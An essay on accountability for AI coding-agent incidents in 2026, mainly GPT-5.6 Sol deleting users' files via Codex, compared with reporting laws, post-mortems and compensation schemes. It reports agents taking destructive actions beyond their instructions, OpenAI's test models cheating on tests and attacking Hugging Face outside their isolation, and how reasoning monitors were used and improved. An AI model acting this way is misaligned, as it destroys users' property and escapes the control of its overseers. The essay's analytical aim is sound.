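OpenAI's main advice in the system card was to supervise coding agents, especially during long tasks. One argument is that if users had this advice and ignored it, they accepted the risk. Vaughan similarly argues that the deletions "are not a model bug", because the model provides the ability to act and the tool sets the limits, and that users should give an agent access only to what they are prepared to lose.

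This argument has some merit, at least for a professional programmer who removes a safeguard labelled "danger", but a beginner who only wanted the app to stop asking questions has a better excuse.

But the advice to supervise was hard to follow. Before the general release, thezvi objected that users were increasingly not supervising the work and that this was "the whole idea" of an agent. Ultra mode makes supervision even harder because the main agent starts its own helpers. Shumer noticed the deletion and stopped it, but he still lost most of his files.

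Vaughan's division between model and tool also matters less when one company makes both. OpenAI knew from its tests that Sol overreached more often, and unlike users, it could change both the model's training and which commands Codex would refuse to run. Vaughan reports that on 16 July, a week after the release, OpenAI updated Codex's command-line version to recognise more forms of forced deletion. Such a filter can't catch every command a model might invent, but OpenAI could presumably have added these forms just as easily before the release. OpenAI also reduced the risk through training. According to its card for GPT-6 Astra, a later model, Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to cause data loss and similar harm.

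Product law reflects this difference in control. Under both the EU's new directive and the American Law Institute's influential summary of product liability law, a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. A warning can even help the user's claim, because it proves that the company knew about the danger.

If courts relied too heavily on that proof, companies would have a reason to test or publish less. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unflattering comparison with its previous model. Courts should treat the card as evidence of what OpenAI knew, then ask whether it took reasonable precautions, including getting the warning to the people who needed it.

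### How other companies have to notify people

No law appears to have required Sottiaux's post. Companies in other fields have duties to report certain dangers and losses, some with short deadlines.

| Practice | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | A security breach that destroys, loses or exposes personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours, where feasible | Data protection authority | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
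| GDPR, Article 34 | A breach likely to put people at high risk | Without undue delay | The people whose data it is | The same |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | A defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | 24 hours after the company has the information | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Up to $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series |
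| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A software flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller one | National cybersecurity team and the EU agency ENISA, plus affected users | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| Ordinary security advisory | The company confirms a flaw | None in general | Users and the public | Usually none |
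| Cloud status page | The host decides that a service is disrupted | None in general | Customers and the public | Usually none |

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, comes closest to covering deleted files, because accidental destruction counts as a breach even if nobody steals anything. But the duty to notify falls on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. If an agent wipes a German freelancer's laptop, the controller of the client records on it is probably the freelancer or the client, not OpenAI, which may never have received them. The freelancer could therefore have to report the loss to the authorities within 72 hours, or tell the client without delay if the client is the controller.

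A family that loses its photographs has no such duty, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities. The family also has no right to a notice from OpenAI under Articles 33 and 34 unless OpenAI was the controller of the photographs, which would be hard to argue if they were only on the family's disk.

American product law is better at reaching other people at risk. After a company reports a dangerous heater, it usually agrees on a recall with the Commission, announces it publicly and contacts the buyers it can identify. It offers them a repair, replacement or refund, even if they never complained. But the Act deals with death, injury and illness, so a program that deletes files without hurting anyone doesn't qualify, however many people it affects.

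An AI company could still copy the method. Heater makers often don't know who owns their heaters, but Codex users sign in with an account, so OpenAI could have shown a notice in the app to everyone using full access. Such a notice is meant for people like the user who lost 1.5 TB with Sol and had never heard of the problem.

Security advisories are a better model for what a warning should contain. A good advisory lists the affected versions, the conditions that trigger the flaw, its severity and the version that fixes it. Many carry a CVE number, an identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Sottiaux's post, quoted by Willison, gave the conditions, including that automatic review was off and that the model tried to change HOME, the variable programs use to find the user's home directory. Users had to look in the Codex release notes to find out which version was safer.

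OpenAI also left the finding out of places a careful user might have looked later. On 3 August, it added material on a different risk, hidden malicious instructions, to the GPT-5.6 card, but as of 25 August it had added nothing about the July deletions to the card's sections on destructive actions and overreach. Another card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), covered new ChatGPT versions in August and has no section on destructive actions, although Codex users were still running the July models.

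The Cyber Resilience Act has required some security notices in the EU since 11 September 2026, too late for the July losses. One trigger is an attacker exploiting a flaw, which wouldn't cover an agent that gets a path wrong. The other is a severe incident, which might cover a sandbox failure because it includes harm to a product's ability to protect important data. The forum user who saw a sandbox error just before the files disappeared would therefore have a better argument than Shumer, who was running without a sandbox.

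Cloud status pages would have helped least, because hosts use them for outages and a deletion isn't one.

### AI incident laws and a wiped home directory

Several new laws require AI companies to report incidents. Suppose Codex, in full-access mode, wipes the home directory of a subscriber who has no backup. This costs the subscriber $5,000 and injures nobody.

| Law | Deadline and recipient | Penalty | Does the loss qualify? |
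|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | No |
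| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Usually 15 days, to a national market surveillance authority | Set by each member state | No, because a general coding agent is not a high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force since August 2025 | Without undue delay, to the EU's AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Possibly, as serious harm to property |

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models and defines four kinds of "critical safety incident." Two require death or bodily injury, either from someone tampering with or stealing the model or from the developer losing control of it. The other two are harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

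A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If each wiped home directory counted as $5,000 in damage, Codex would have to wipe more than 200,000 of them to pass that threshold. The model would also have to be doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's or user's control. Deleting files because of a mistaken path doesn't easily fit any of these.

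SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments in it, but only those for catastrophic risks. The law therefore didn't require OpenAI's pages on overwritten files and overreach, and OpenAI could leave them out of the next card.

New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026, and the act's definition of an incident now closely follows California's. New York's reporting deadline is shorter, but that makes no difference to a user whose loss falls outside the definition.

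Article 73 defines harm more broadly. A serious incident includes serious harm to property, as well as death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run a power grid. A general coding agent isn't a high-risk system, although a company could build it into one.

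Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Reporting under Article 73 has little practical effect until those rules apply, because it applies only to high-risk systems.

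Article 55 is more promising. It applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, whatever the models are for, and uses the same definition of a serious incident. The voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed sets a 15-day deadline for reporting serious harm to property. It is unclear whether personal files count as property. The EU's product liability directive lists damage to property and the destruction of data separately, which suggests that files are not property. A regulator could also decide that a $5,000 loss isn't serious, or that only a series of such losses is.

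High reporting thresholds leave regulators more time for severe incidents, such as a model helping someone make a weapon, because they don't have to process a form for every lost folder. But a regulator could get most of the benefit of those smaller reports from a quarterly count of confirmed deletions, broken down by model and permission setting.

### Incident databases and the people missing from them

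Without compulsory reports, outsiders depend on collections that volunteers and international organisations build from public sources. The AI Incident Database gave the Shumer and Lemos losses separate entries, which is useful because they need different fixes and researchers can cite and count each one.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to find and classify incidents in the news. Its entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* combines the complaints and classifies them as an AI incident with economic or property harm. So a wiped home directory counts as an incident under the OECD's definition, though nobody has to report it. The monitor covers far more news than a team of editors could, and its shared categories let governments compare events in different countries.

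The OECD entry is less reliable on causes. Its AI-generated explanation attributes the losses to the model's "misalignment in interpreting user instructions and permissions", but Ticong reported at the time that nobody had confirmed a single flaw, and OpenAI later blamed a mistake over a directory. The entry also describes the affected users as global, though complaints by a few developers are weak evidence for that. The OECD warns that the entries don't represent its official views.

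Collections like these over-represent well-known victims because journalists are more likely to cover their losses. Suppose that 100,000 people lose files to an agent, that 1% of them are well known, and that the press covers half of the well-known people's losses but only one in 1,000 of everyone else's. The news would then include 500 well-known victims and 99 others, so well-known people would make up 83% of the entries but only 1% of the victims. These figures are invented, but any large difference in coverage would distort the collection in the same direction.

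The distortion can mislead readers about causes. Someone who relied on the July coverage would conclude that the danger began with GPT-5.6 and mainly affected experienced developers. But the Australian user's post in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* reported a problem with GPT-5.4. The post also gave the date and time, the app, the permission mode and the operating system. It is more useful to an investigator than the OECD entry, but journalists were under no obligation to read it.

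Direct reporting would bring in more of these people. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission runs SaferProducts.gov, where anyone can report harm or a risk of harm from a consumer product. The Commission sends each complete report to the manufacturer for comment and normally publishes it. Some people blame the wrong product and others never learn that the site exists, but a person with no followers can still get a report to the manufacturer. SB 53 also requires California to let the public report incidents, but only those that meet its definition, which would not cover a wiped home directory.

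## Publishing the cause

An incident database can record that an agent deleted someone's files, but usually only the companies involved have enough evidence to explain why. They can publish their findings in a post-mortem. Software companies have written post-mortems about outages for many years, so engineers largely agree on what a good one contains.

### What a good post-mortem contains

OpenAI's outage write-up, *Codex, Connectors, Search, Agent, Deep Research, Custom GPTs, Project Sharing, ChatGPT Record* (2025), describes how business and education customers lost Codex and several other features for part of 2 October 2025.

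A post-mortem needs a timeline. OpenAI reports that this outage began at 11:47 am Pacific time, that it detected the problem at 12:28 pm and fixed it at 2:11 pm, and that service fully recovered at 6:19 pm. A customer can work out that OpenAI took 41 minutes to notice the problem. A timeline also makes the rest of the account easier to check. Elsewhere in the write-up, OpenAI says it deployed a fix within the first hour, but the timeline contradicts this.

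Readers also need to know how many people the fault affected and how badly. OpenAI says the fault affected all Enterprise and Edu workspaces, but doesn't estimate the number of people. After a deletion, the company should find out how much data users recovered. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) reports that Bruno Lemos had manually backed up his database an hour before GPT-5.6 Sol emptied it, so he may have lost only about an hour's data.

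The company should explain how it detected the fault, because if it found out from customer complaints, it needs better monitoring. In October, OpenAI relied on internal reports and automated alerts.

An update caused the outage by accidentally giving every workspace a very restrictive set of permissions. OpenAI's write-up includes little about the contributing conditions, which are whatever allowed the cause to do so much damage. It mentions that stored copies of the old settings slowed the recovery, but not why nobody caught the mistake before the update reached every workspace.

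Finally, a post-mortem should list corrective actions with dates. OpenAI said it would introduce such updates in phases and improve its alerts but gave no dates, so a customer reading the write-up a year later can't tell whether it has done either.

### Why engineers leave out blame

Many software companies write "blameless" post-mortems, in which they describe what people did but don't punish them for their mistakes. John Allspaw, who worked at the online marketplace Etsy, argued for this in a 2012 essay, and Google's 2016 handbook on running reliable services recommends it too. The practice comes from fields such as aviation and medicine, where people can die if someone hides a mistake.

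An engineer who typed a disastrous command knows better than anyone why it seemed right. If they could be fired for telling the truth, they will probably leave things out, and the company will learn less. Firing the engineer also doesn't stop the next one from typing the same command. In a blameless post-mortem, the company therefore asks why the action made sense to the engineer and why nothing stopped it.

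This protects employees from their managers, but the company still has duties to its customers. It can keep the engineer's name private and still admit that it was at fault and pay for the damage.

Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI used similar language about a model when he wrote that GPT-5.6 had made "an honest mistake". But a model has no job to lose, and leniency won't make it more candid. The useful part of the practice is asking why nothing stopped the action, or in this case, why Codex ran the command.

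### OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-5.6 deletions

Programs often keep their settings in the user's home directory. To test a program without touching the real settings, a programmer can point the HOME variable at an empty temporary folder, run the test and then delete the folder. In the post that Willison (2026) quotes, Sottiaux described a failed attempt at something similar.

He didn't explain why changing HOME had failed to protect the real directory. One plausible reason is that coding agents often run each command in a fresh session, so variables set in one command are lost before the next. If a model changes HOME in one command and deletes whatever HOME refers to in the next, it deletes the real home directory. On Windows, the PowerShell command language doesn't let a script change its own HOME variable, so the change fails, but a later line can still run and delete the real directory.

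Sub-agents may also have contributed. A sub-agent used a wrong path in Matt Shumer's case, according to the AI Incident Database, and another did in Joey Kudish's, according to Ticong. Sottiaux's July post doesn't mention sub-agents.

Besides the extra safeguards and the post-mortem, Sottiaux promised to change the developer message (the standing instructions that Codex gives the model), according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026).

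According to Vaughan, Codex blocked the most common form of forced deletion, whatever permissions the user had chosen, even before the 16 July update extended its filter for such commands. That is hard to reconcile with Shumer's loss, because the command in the AI Incident Database's entry has exactly that form. The filter may not have worked in full-access mode, or may have recognised only certain folders. A full post-mortem should have explained the discrepancy.

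It should also have covered auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions. Sottiaux said the deletions happened mostly with auto-review off. But Vaughan describes an April case in which an agent deleted a user's whole project with auto-review on, after the reviewing model approved the cleanup. On 13 July, OpenAI reversed a faulty change to auto-review's instructions. These events may have had nothing to do with the July losses, but users deciding whether to rely on auto-review had reason to want to know about them.

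OpenAI gave a further explanation in August. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reports that Sottiaux said the agent had reused system variables such as HOME for temporary cleanup. OpenAI had told Codex to stop doing this, tightened the automatic checks on risky deletions and given its models extra safety training. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a summary of The Decoder's coverage dated 20 August, adds that Codex now checks the target before deleting it.

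Checking which folder a command will delete is a better safeguard than looking for dangerous wording, because a model can write the same deletion in many ways. If the program works out the folder, it can recognise the home directory however the model wrote the path. The check might still miss a script that deletes files itself.

Renascence also reports that OpenAI closed a route by which users could enter full-access mode unintentionally. In July, OpenAI had presented full access as a setting that the affected users had enabled. If Renascence is right, some of them may have entered the mode by accident, without knowingly accepting the risk. Shumer acknowledged using it, but the forum user who reported a loss under default permissions may have been in it without knowing. It is unclear how users could enter the mode by accident or how many did.

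OpenAI does not appear to have published the full post-mortem. It may have meant the August explanation to fulfil its promise, but the reports of that explanation contain only a cause and a list of fixes, with no timeline, no number of affected users and no account of why testing didn't catch the fault before release.

OpenAI may have delayed publication because, three days after Sottiaux's post, it found that its own agents had broken into its research systems, and it spent the next weeks investigating. Still, the Codex team had understood the deletions well enough to fix them, so it should have been able to write a few pages on what it had found.

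### Fuller accounts of other failures

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, published a much more detailed account of its outage of 19 and 20 October 2025. The outage began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Two copies of an automatic program were updating DynamoDB's internet addresses. One was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no addresses. Amazon's summary traces the failure through the other services, with times to the minute, but gives no estimate of how many customers were cut off.

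Anthropic's post-mortem of September 2025 gives better figures. Three overlapping faults had made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. One of them sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. About 30% of people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Anthropic said that its tests had missed the problem and that its privacy rules, which limit engineers' access to conversations, had slowed the investigation.

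In April 2026, Anthropic published another post-mortem after weeks of complaints about Claude Code. It traced the complaints to three changes and gave the dates when it made and reversed each one. One change told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026) says this broke the coding quality of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model. Anthropic also reset usage limits for all subscribers, including those who hadn't complained.

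OpenAI's longest account concerns the break-in of July 2026, when models it was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises a technical report that OpenAI published the same day, 26 August. OpenAI disclosed several embarrassing facts, including that one of its teams had noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July hadn't understood how important those signs were. It also hadn't monitored the models' written reasoning in these tests, though it already did so for many of its models. OpenAI said that the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. The system it had in July might not have done as well, because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors.

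It also announced specific changes. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the time of the report, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour independently, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts. Their analysis ran to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR called the arrangement an excellent precedent.

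But Forlini found gaps. OpenAI didn't publish the instructions it had given the agents, and its report was less technical than Hugging Face's July report, which included lines of code. The most serious limitation may be that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. They could check what the agents did during the attack, but their assignment didn't cover why OpenAI had missed the warnings that began in May.

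| Account | Timeline | Number affected | Detection | Cause | Contributing conditions | Corrective actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on the GPT-5.6 deletions, July and August 2026 | None reported | "A handful of reports" | Users' reports | Confusion over HOME | Full access, no sandbox, no auto-review | Listed, mostly without dates |
| OpenAI on its outage, October 2025 | To the minute | All business and education workspaces, no count of people | Alerts and internal reports, after 41 minutes | Wrong permissions in an update | Barely covered | Listed without dates |
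| Anthropic on worse answers, September 2025 | By day | Percentages of requests and users | Users' complaints | Three faults | Weak tests, limited access to conversations | Fixes dated, later improvements not |
| Anthropic on Claude Code, April 2026 | By day | Products and models, no count of people | Users' complaints | Three changes | Tests that missed the effects | Reversals dated, later improvements not |
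| AWS on its outage, October 2025 | To the minute | Services, no count of customers | Engineers found the source in 50 minutes | Two programs interfering with each other | Other services' dependence on DynamoDB | Faulty automation switched off, other work undated |
| OpenAI on the Hugging Face break-in, August 2026 | By day, from May | The companies affected, no customers of OpenAI | Security alert on 19 July, about a week late | Agents cheating on tests and weak isolation | No monitoring of reasoning in these tests, missed warnings | Some already in force, others undated |

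The account of the deletions is the weakest of the six, and the only one about customers losing their own property. OpenAI could have said when it received the first report, how many reports it had received since March and when it released each safeguard, all without access to anyone's disk. A lack of evidence may innocently explain other gaps, because much of the evidence about a deletion is on the user's disk, while the evidence about an outage is in the company's own records. Railway had its own records of the PocketOS deletion and published an account within days.

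Outsiders can also hold other companies to the standard a thorough report sets. In September, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic about three cybersecurity incidents involving its models. He asked the company to commit to a report of "comparable depth" to OpenAI's, with a complete timeline, and to say when it would appear. He also complained that because Anthropic had withheld its logs, nobody outside the company could test its claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents. In Bovens's terms, Casar was acting as a forum, though a letter from one congressman can't compel an answer.

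### Why an agent's actions are hard to explain

An engineer can often reproduce a fault in an ordinary program by repeating the steps that led to it. This is much harder with an agent. The deletion may destroy the local log, as it probably did for the first user in the Codex forum thread. Even if the log is complete, the model may not repeat the mistake, because its output is partly random and the same request can produce different commands.

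If a model makes a particular mistake once in 5,000 attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ. An investigator would therefore need about 15,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An AI company can run that many, which a user can't realistically do, and can also change one condition at a time to measure whether the mistake becomes more or less common.

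OpenAI did something like this after the Hugging Face break-in. It built a test of how often a model would attack the systems around it, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of ordinary ChatGPT. This is good evidence about which conditions make such behaviour likely, though it can't show why an agent acted as it did in a particular case. OpenAI could have published a similar comparison for deletions, with sub-agents on and off or with HOME set in different ways.

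An agent's own account can't settle what happened, because it is generated text, like the PocketOS agent's confession. According to 鹭羽, when Shumer asked Sol what had happened, it replied that it had caused a serious loss of data and had found and stopped the process still deleting files. But the AI Incident Database reports that Shumer stopped the process. Both accounts could be partly true if Sol stopped it after Shumer intervened.

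An agent's explanation is more useful when someone can check it against a log. Willison (2025) quotes Claude explaining how another session of Claude Code had deleted most of the contents of a user's Mac. Claude pointed to a command in the user's log that listed three project folders followed by the symbol for the home directory. Anyone who knows the command can see that it would delete everything in that directory. Claude only helped to find the right line in the log, which shows what happened but not why the model added the symbol.

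### Amazon, Kiro and "user error"

A company can influence who gets the blame by choosing which event to call the cause, even when everyone agrees on what happened. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AWS outage in December 2025 had followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. The newspaper's sources said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon called this "user error". Amazon said that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any tool.

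Both accounts could be accurate. The engineer's permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent chose to delete. If Amazon calls the permissions the cause, the remedy is to restrict engineers' access, but if it calls the agent's choice the cause, it also has to change Kiro. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the first explanation.

"User error" is also where engineers running a blameless post-mortem would start asking questions. Amazon's engineers were the users, but Amazon also made the tool and ran the systems, so it controlled every safeguard that could have stopped the change. In March, Amazon came closer to answering such questions when discussing a separate series of outages on its shopping site. It said AI was involved in only one of them and hadn't caused it, but admitted that its systems had let a user error "have broader impact than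 it should have".

An internal document originally listed changes made with the help of generative AI as a factor in that "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference disappeared before the meeting at which staff were to discuss it. Without a published investigation, outsiders can't tell whether somebody removed it because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

Harmed users sometimes accept blame more readily than companies do. Nolan reports that Claude Code destroyed the live version of engineer Alexey Grigorev's website, including a database with years of course material. A small setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the tools to misidentify which systems were real. AWS support helped him recover the data, and he wrote publicly that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". His account is useful to other programmers, but he could explain only his own part in the failure,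 and Anthropic hadn't answered Fortune's request for comment before the article appeared.

### Objections to publishing

Fear of lawsuits is probably the strongest reason for a company to say little. If OpenAI writes that it should have blocked a command, a lawyer for someone who lost files will quote the sentence in court. Under American evidence rules, a claimant generally can't use a later repair to prove that the company was careless or its product defective, but courts may still admit the company's own analysis of what went wrong.

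A company that stays silent may still have to reveal the evidence, because a court can often order it to hand over internal documents. CrowdStrike published a detailed analysis of its faulty update while Delta was threatening to sue. Legislators could also protect such reports more fully. American law bars people who sue over a plane crash from using the official report's conclusions as evidence, but lets them use the investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI incidents would let companies be franker about causes, and harmed users could still use the facts in court.

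Security is a serious objection to publishing the cause when a fault could help an attacker. A company that has found a way into its own systems, or someone else's, should fix it before publishing the details, which usually justifies a delay of weeks or months. The objection hardly applies to the GPT-5.6 deletions, because no attacker was involved and knowing how HOME caused them mainly helps people avoid them.

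Companies have a reason to leave out trade secrets. OpenAI may not want competitors to see how it trains its models or exactly how it instructs them. But a company can often describe a cause without revealing much. In its April post-mortem, Anthropic disclosed the instruction about 25 words but not the rest of its methods. Codex's command-line version is open source, so competitors can already read much of the code that checks commands. An outside investigator can also examine confidential material and publish only the conclusions, as METR and Redwood did.

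Publishing also takes staff time, and no company can write 37 pages about every lost folder. But a company could reasonably write one post-mortem for each fault and add to it as new reports come in. Several people losing their home directories to the same mistake in one month is enough to justify a post-mortem.

### Whether users can learn what happened to their own files

A public post-mortem explains a fault in general, but a harmed user also needs to know whether that fault caused their loss. In *On August 12, 2026, between approximately 21:48 and 21:55, a recursive deletion* (2026), the Windows user who lost much of a system drive asked which path or variable the agent had passed to the deletion command, and how the computer had turned it into a location on the disk. The explanation about home directories doesn't obviously fit this case, because the deletion affected the root of the drive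 and the folder for installed programs. The deletion also happened almost four weeks after OpenAI's first fixes.

In Europe, the GDPR gives users a right to some of this. They can ask a company for a free copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the company must normally respond within a month. Session records linked to someone's account should usually qualify, so an individual subscriber could ask OpenAI for the commands its model produced. When the customer is a business, it may have to provide the data to its own staff, because the AI company often only processes the data on the business's behalf.

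It is less clear whether the right covers the company's conclusions. The EU's highest court has held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the candidate's personal data, but that the legal analysis in an immigration file is not the applicant's. A court could treat an engineer's note about why an agent wiped a person's drive either way. California gives its residents a similar right to obtain their data, but most Americans would have to sue and ask the court for the records.

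English hospitals have had a stricter duty since 2014. When care causes a patient significant harm, the hospital must tell the patient, apologise and later write to them with the results of its enquiries. Under English law, an apology isn't by itself an admission of negligence. Losing files is rarely as bad as being injured by a surgeon, but the duty exists mainly because the organisation has most of the evidence and the harmed person has to live with the result, which is also true when an agent loses a user's files.

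AI companies have no general duty to share their findings with users whose files an agent deletes, but there is a good moral case for one. Users need the findings to decide whether to pay for recovery, whether to make a claim and whether the agent is safe to use again. If the agent wasn't responsible, they need to know so they can look for the real cause.

The company can't investigate every report in depth, and it will sometimes have to answer that it doesn't know. But Sottiaux said OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports in July, so it presumably had findings on each of them. It could have sent those findings to the people who had lost the files, with one email to each. The August user's questions would have taken more work, but OpenAI could have answered several of them from the session log if it still had the log. It could have done so without publishing anything, because the user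 had asked for a private channel.

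## What a formal claims process would require

A formal claims process is a published procedure with criteria, deadlines and appeal, open to every harmed user on the same terms. It sets out in advance what a successful claimant is owed. Without one, users who lost files in July would not have known what a finding in their favour entitled them to, even if OpenAI had emailed them its findings. Airlines, telecoms companies and banks already run procedures like this, and some of their results are relevant to whether AI companies could do the same.

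### The UN criteria for complaint procedures

The best-known standard for complaint procedures outside the courts comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011, but they don't bind companies. Under Principle 22, businesses that have caused or contributed to harm should "provide for or cooperate in" its remediation.

Principle 31 lists criteria for judging whether a complaint procedure works. Shift's *Piloting Principles for Effective Company-Stakeholder Grievance Mechanisms* (2011), a study of the five pilot projects that informed the criteria, names eight: legitimacy, accessibility, predictability, equitability, transparency, rights-compatibility, dialogue and continuous learning.

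According to Ipieca's *Effectiveness criteria*, a procedure is legitimate if its intended users trust it and someone is accountable for running it fairly. It is accessible if they know about it and can get help with using it, and predictable if they know the steps, the likely time and the possible results. It is equitable if claimants can get the information and advice they need to argue their case. Getting that information is difficult when an agent has wiped a disk, because the company may hold the only surviving logs.

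Most of the criteria would suit any dispute in which one side wrote the rules and has most of the evidence, though they were written with people such as factory workers or villagers near a mine in mind, and an agent deleting a user's folder is rarely a human rights abuse.

### Schemes that ignore who the claimant is

Three European schemes set payments regardless of how well known the claimant is. The details below come mainly from the Council of the EU's *Air passenger rights*, the UK telecoms regulator Ofcom's *Automatic compensation*, and the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP fraud reimbursement protections*, which covers British bank transfers.

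| | EU flight compensation | UK telecoms compensation | UK payment fraud reimbursement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Arrival more than three hours late, or cancellation less than 14 days ahead | A fault lasting more than two full working days, a missed engineer visit or a late start | A fraudster tricks a customer into making a bank transfer |
| Amount | €250, €400 or €600, depending on distance | £10.34 a day for a fault, £32.31 for a missed visit, £6.46 a day for a late start | The sum lost, up to £85,000, minus an optional excess of up to £100 |
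| Main exclusions | Extraordinary circumstances beyond the airline's control | Faults the customer caused or prolonged, or that began inside the home | Complicity, gross negligence, claims after 13 months, cards, cash and foreign transfers |
| Company's deadline | 30 days to pay or give reasons, from October 2027 | A bill credit within 30 days of the repair | 5 business days, or up to 35 if the bank needs more information |
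| Outside appeal | Courts and national bodies | An approved dispute service | Financial Ombudsman Service |

The flight payment depends on distance, so a passenger with a million followers gets the same €250 as everyone else on the flight. Someone who missed a funeral also gets the same amount as someone who missed nothing. This is only roughly fair, but passengers don't have to prove how much the three lost hours were worth to them.

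Passengers have had a right to these sums for years, but often had to find out about it themselves. Under a revised EU regulation, airlines will have to send affected passengers instructions for claiming within four days of the end of their journey, according to the European Parliament's *Air passenger rights* (2026). Passengers will have nine months to claim, and an airline that refuses will have to name the extraordinary circumstance it relies on. *Was sich 2027 bei Fluggastrechten in der EU ändert* (2026) adds that the European Commission is to publish a standard claim form in every EU language. SkyRefund's *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026) says most of the new rules will take effect on 23 October 2027.

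The telecoms scheme is simpler still. A household whose broadband stays down for five full days after the two-day wait gets £62.04 and only has to report the fault. The provider normally pays even if a storm or a strike was to blame, so the two sides have little to argue about. The scheme is voluntary, although the companies agreed to it after Ofcom proposed to impose one. ISPreview reports that the scheme's members serve 91% of broadband customers. AI companies could agree on something similar without waiting for a law.

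The fraud scheme is the closest comparison to agents. The victim approved the payment, and many banks used to treat the loss as the customer's responsibility, much as tool makers do when a user has allowed an agent to run commands. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most of these victims. In the first 18 months, victims recovered 88% of the money in eligible claims, or £316 million, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Banks closed 82% of claims within five business days.

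### From the first report to a decision

For deleted files, the process would start with a claim form, which should be on the company's website as well as in the app because the agent may have wiped the computer. Everyone who submits the form should immediately get a claim number and advice to stop writing to the disk. If somebody complains on a forum or on X instead, staff should open a claim for them. An executive who contacts a harmed user should record this in the claim, so that support staff don't assume, as they did at Railway, that somebody else is handling the recovery.

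A claims form doesn't help people who have never heard of it. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study the British regulator commissioned, cites a January 2025 survey in which only 24% of consumers knew about the reimbursement scheme for fraud victims and half of victims asked for their money back. An AI company that confirms a fault could search for the same command in the session records it still holds and write to the people affected, as airlines will soon have to write to delayed passengers.

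When a user opens a claim, the company should also stop routine deletion of the relevant server logs. It should give the user a copy, along with instructions for saving any transcripts on their own computer. The claim form can ask for permission to read the session, which addresses most privacy concerns. If the company loses the logs after receiving the claim, it should accept the user's account of what the logs would have shown. Courts applying the EU's new product liability directive will do something similar when a company withholds evidence.

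Staff would then sort the claims by urgency. An agent that is still deleting things needs attention within minutes, and data that might be recoverable needs it within hours. A person who can't work should come before one who has lost a game.

To establish cause, the investigator only has to decide whether the agent deleted something the user had not asked it to delete. The investigator can leave open whether anyone at the company was careless and why the model chose that command. Explaining the model's choice could take thousands of test runs, and a user with a recovery bill shouldn't have to wait for them. By this test, the developer who lost 48,000 files would have a valid claim if the logs confirmed his account, because he had told the agent to leave the working environment alone. The investigator would refuse the claim of the Mac owner whose Documents folder emptied, because the log contained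 no command to delete the folder, and would send the owner a copy of the log.

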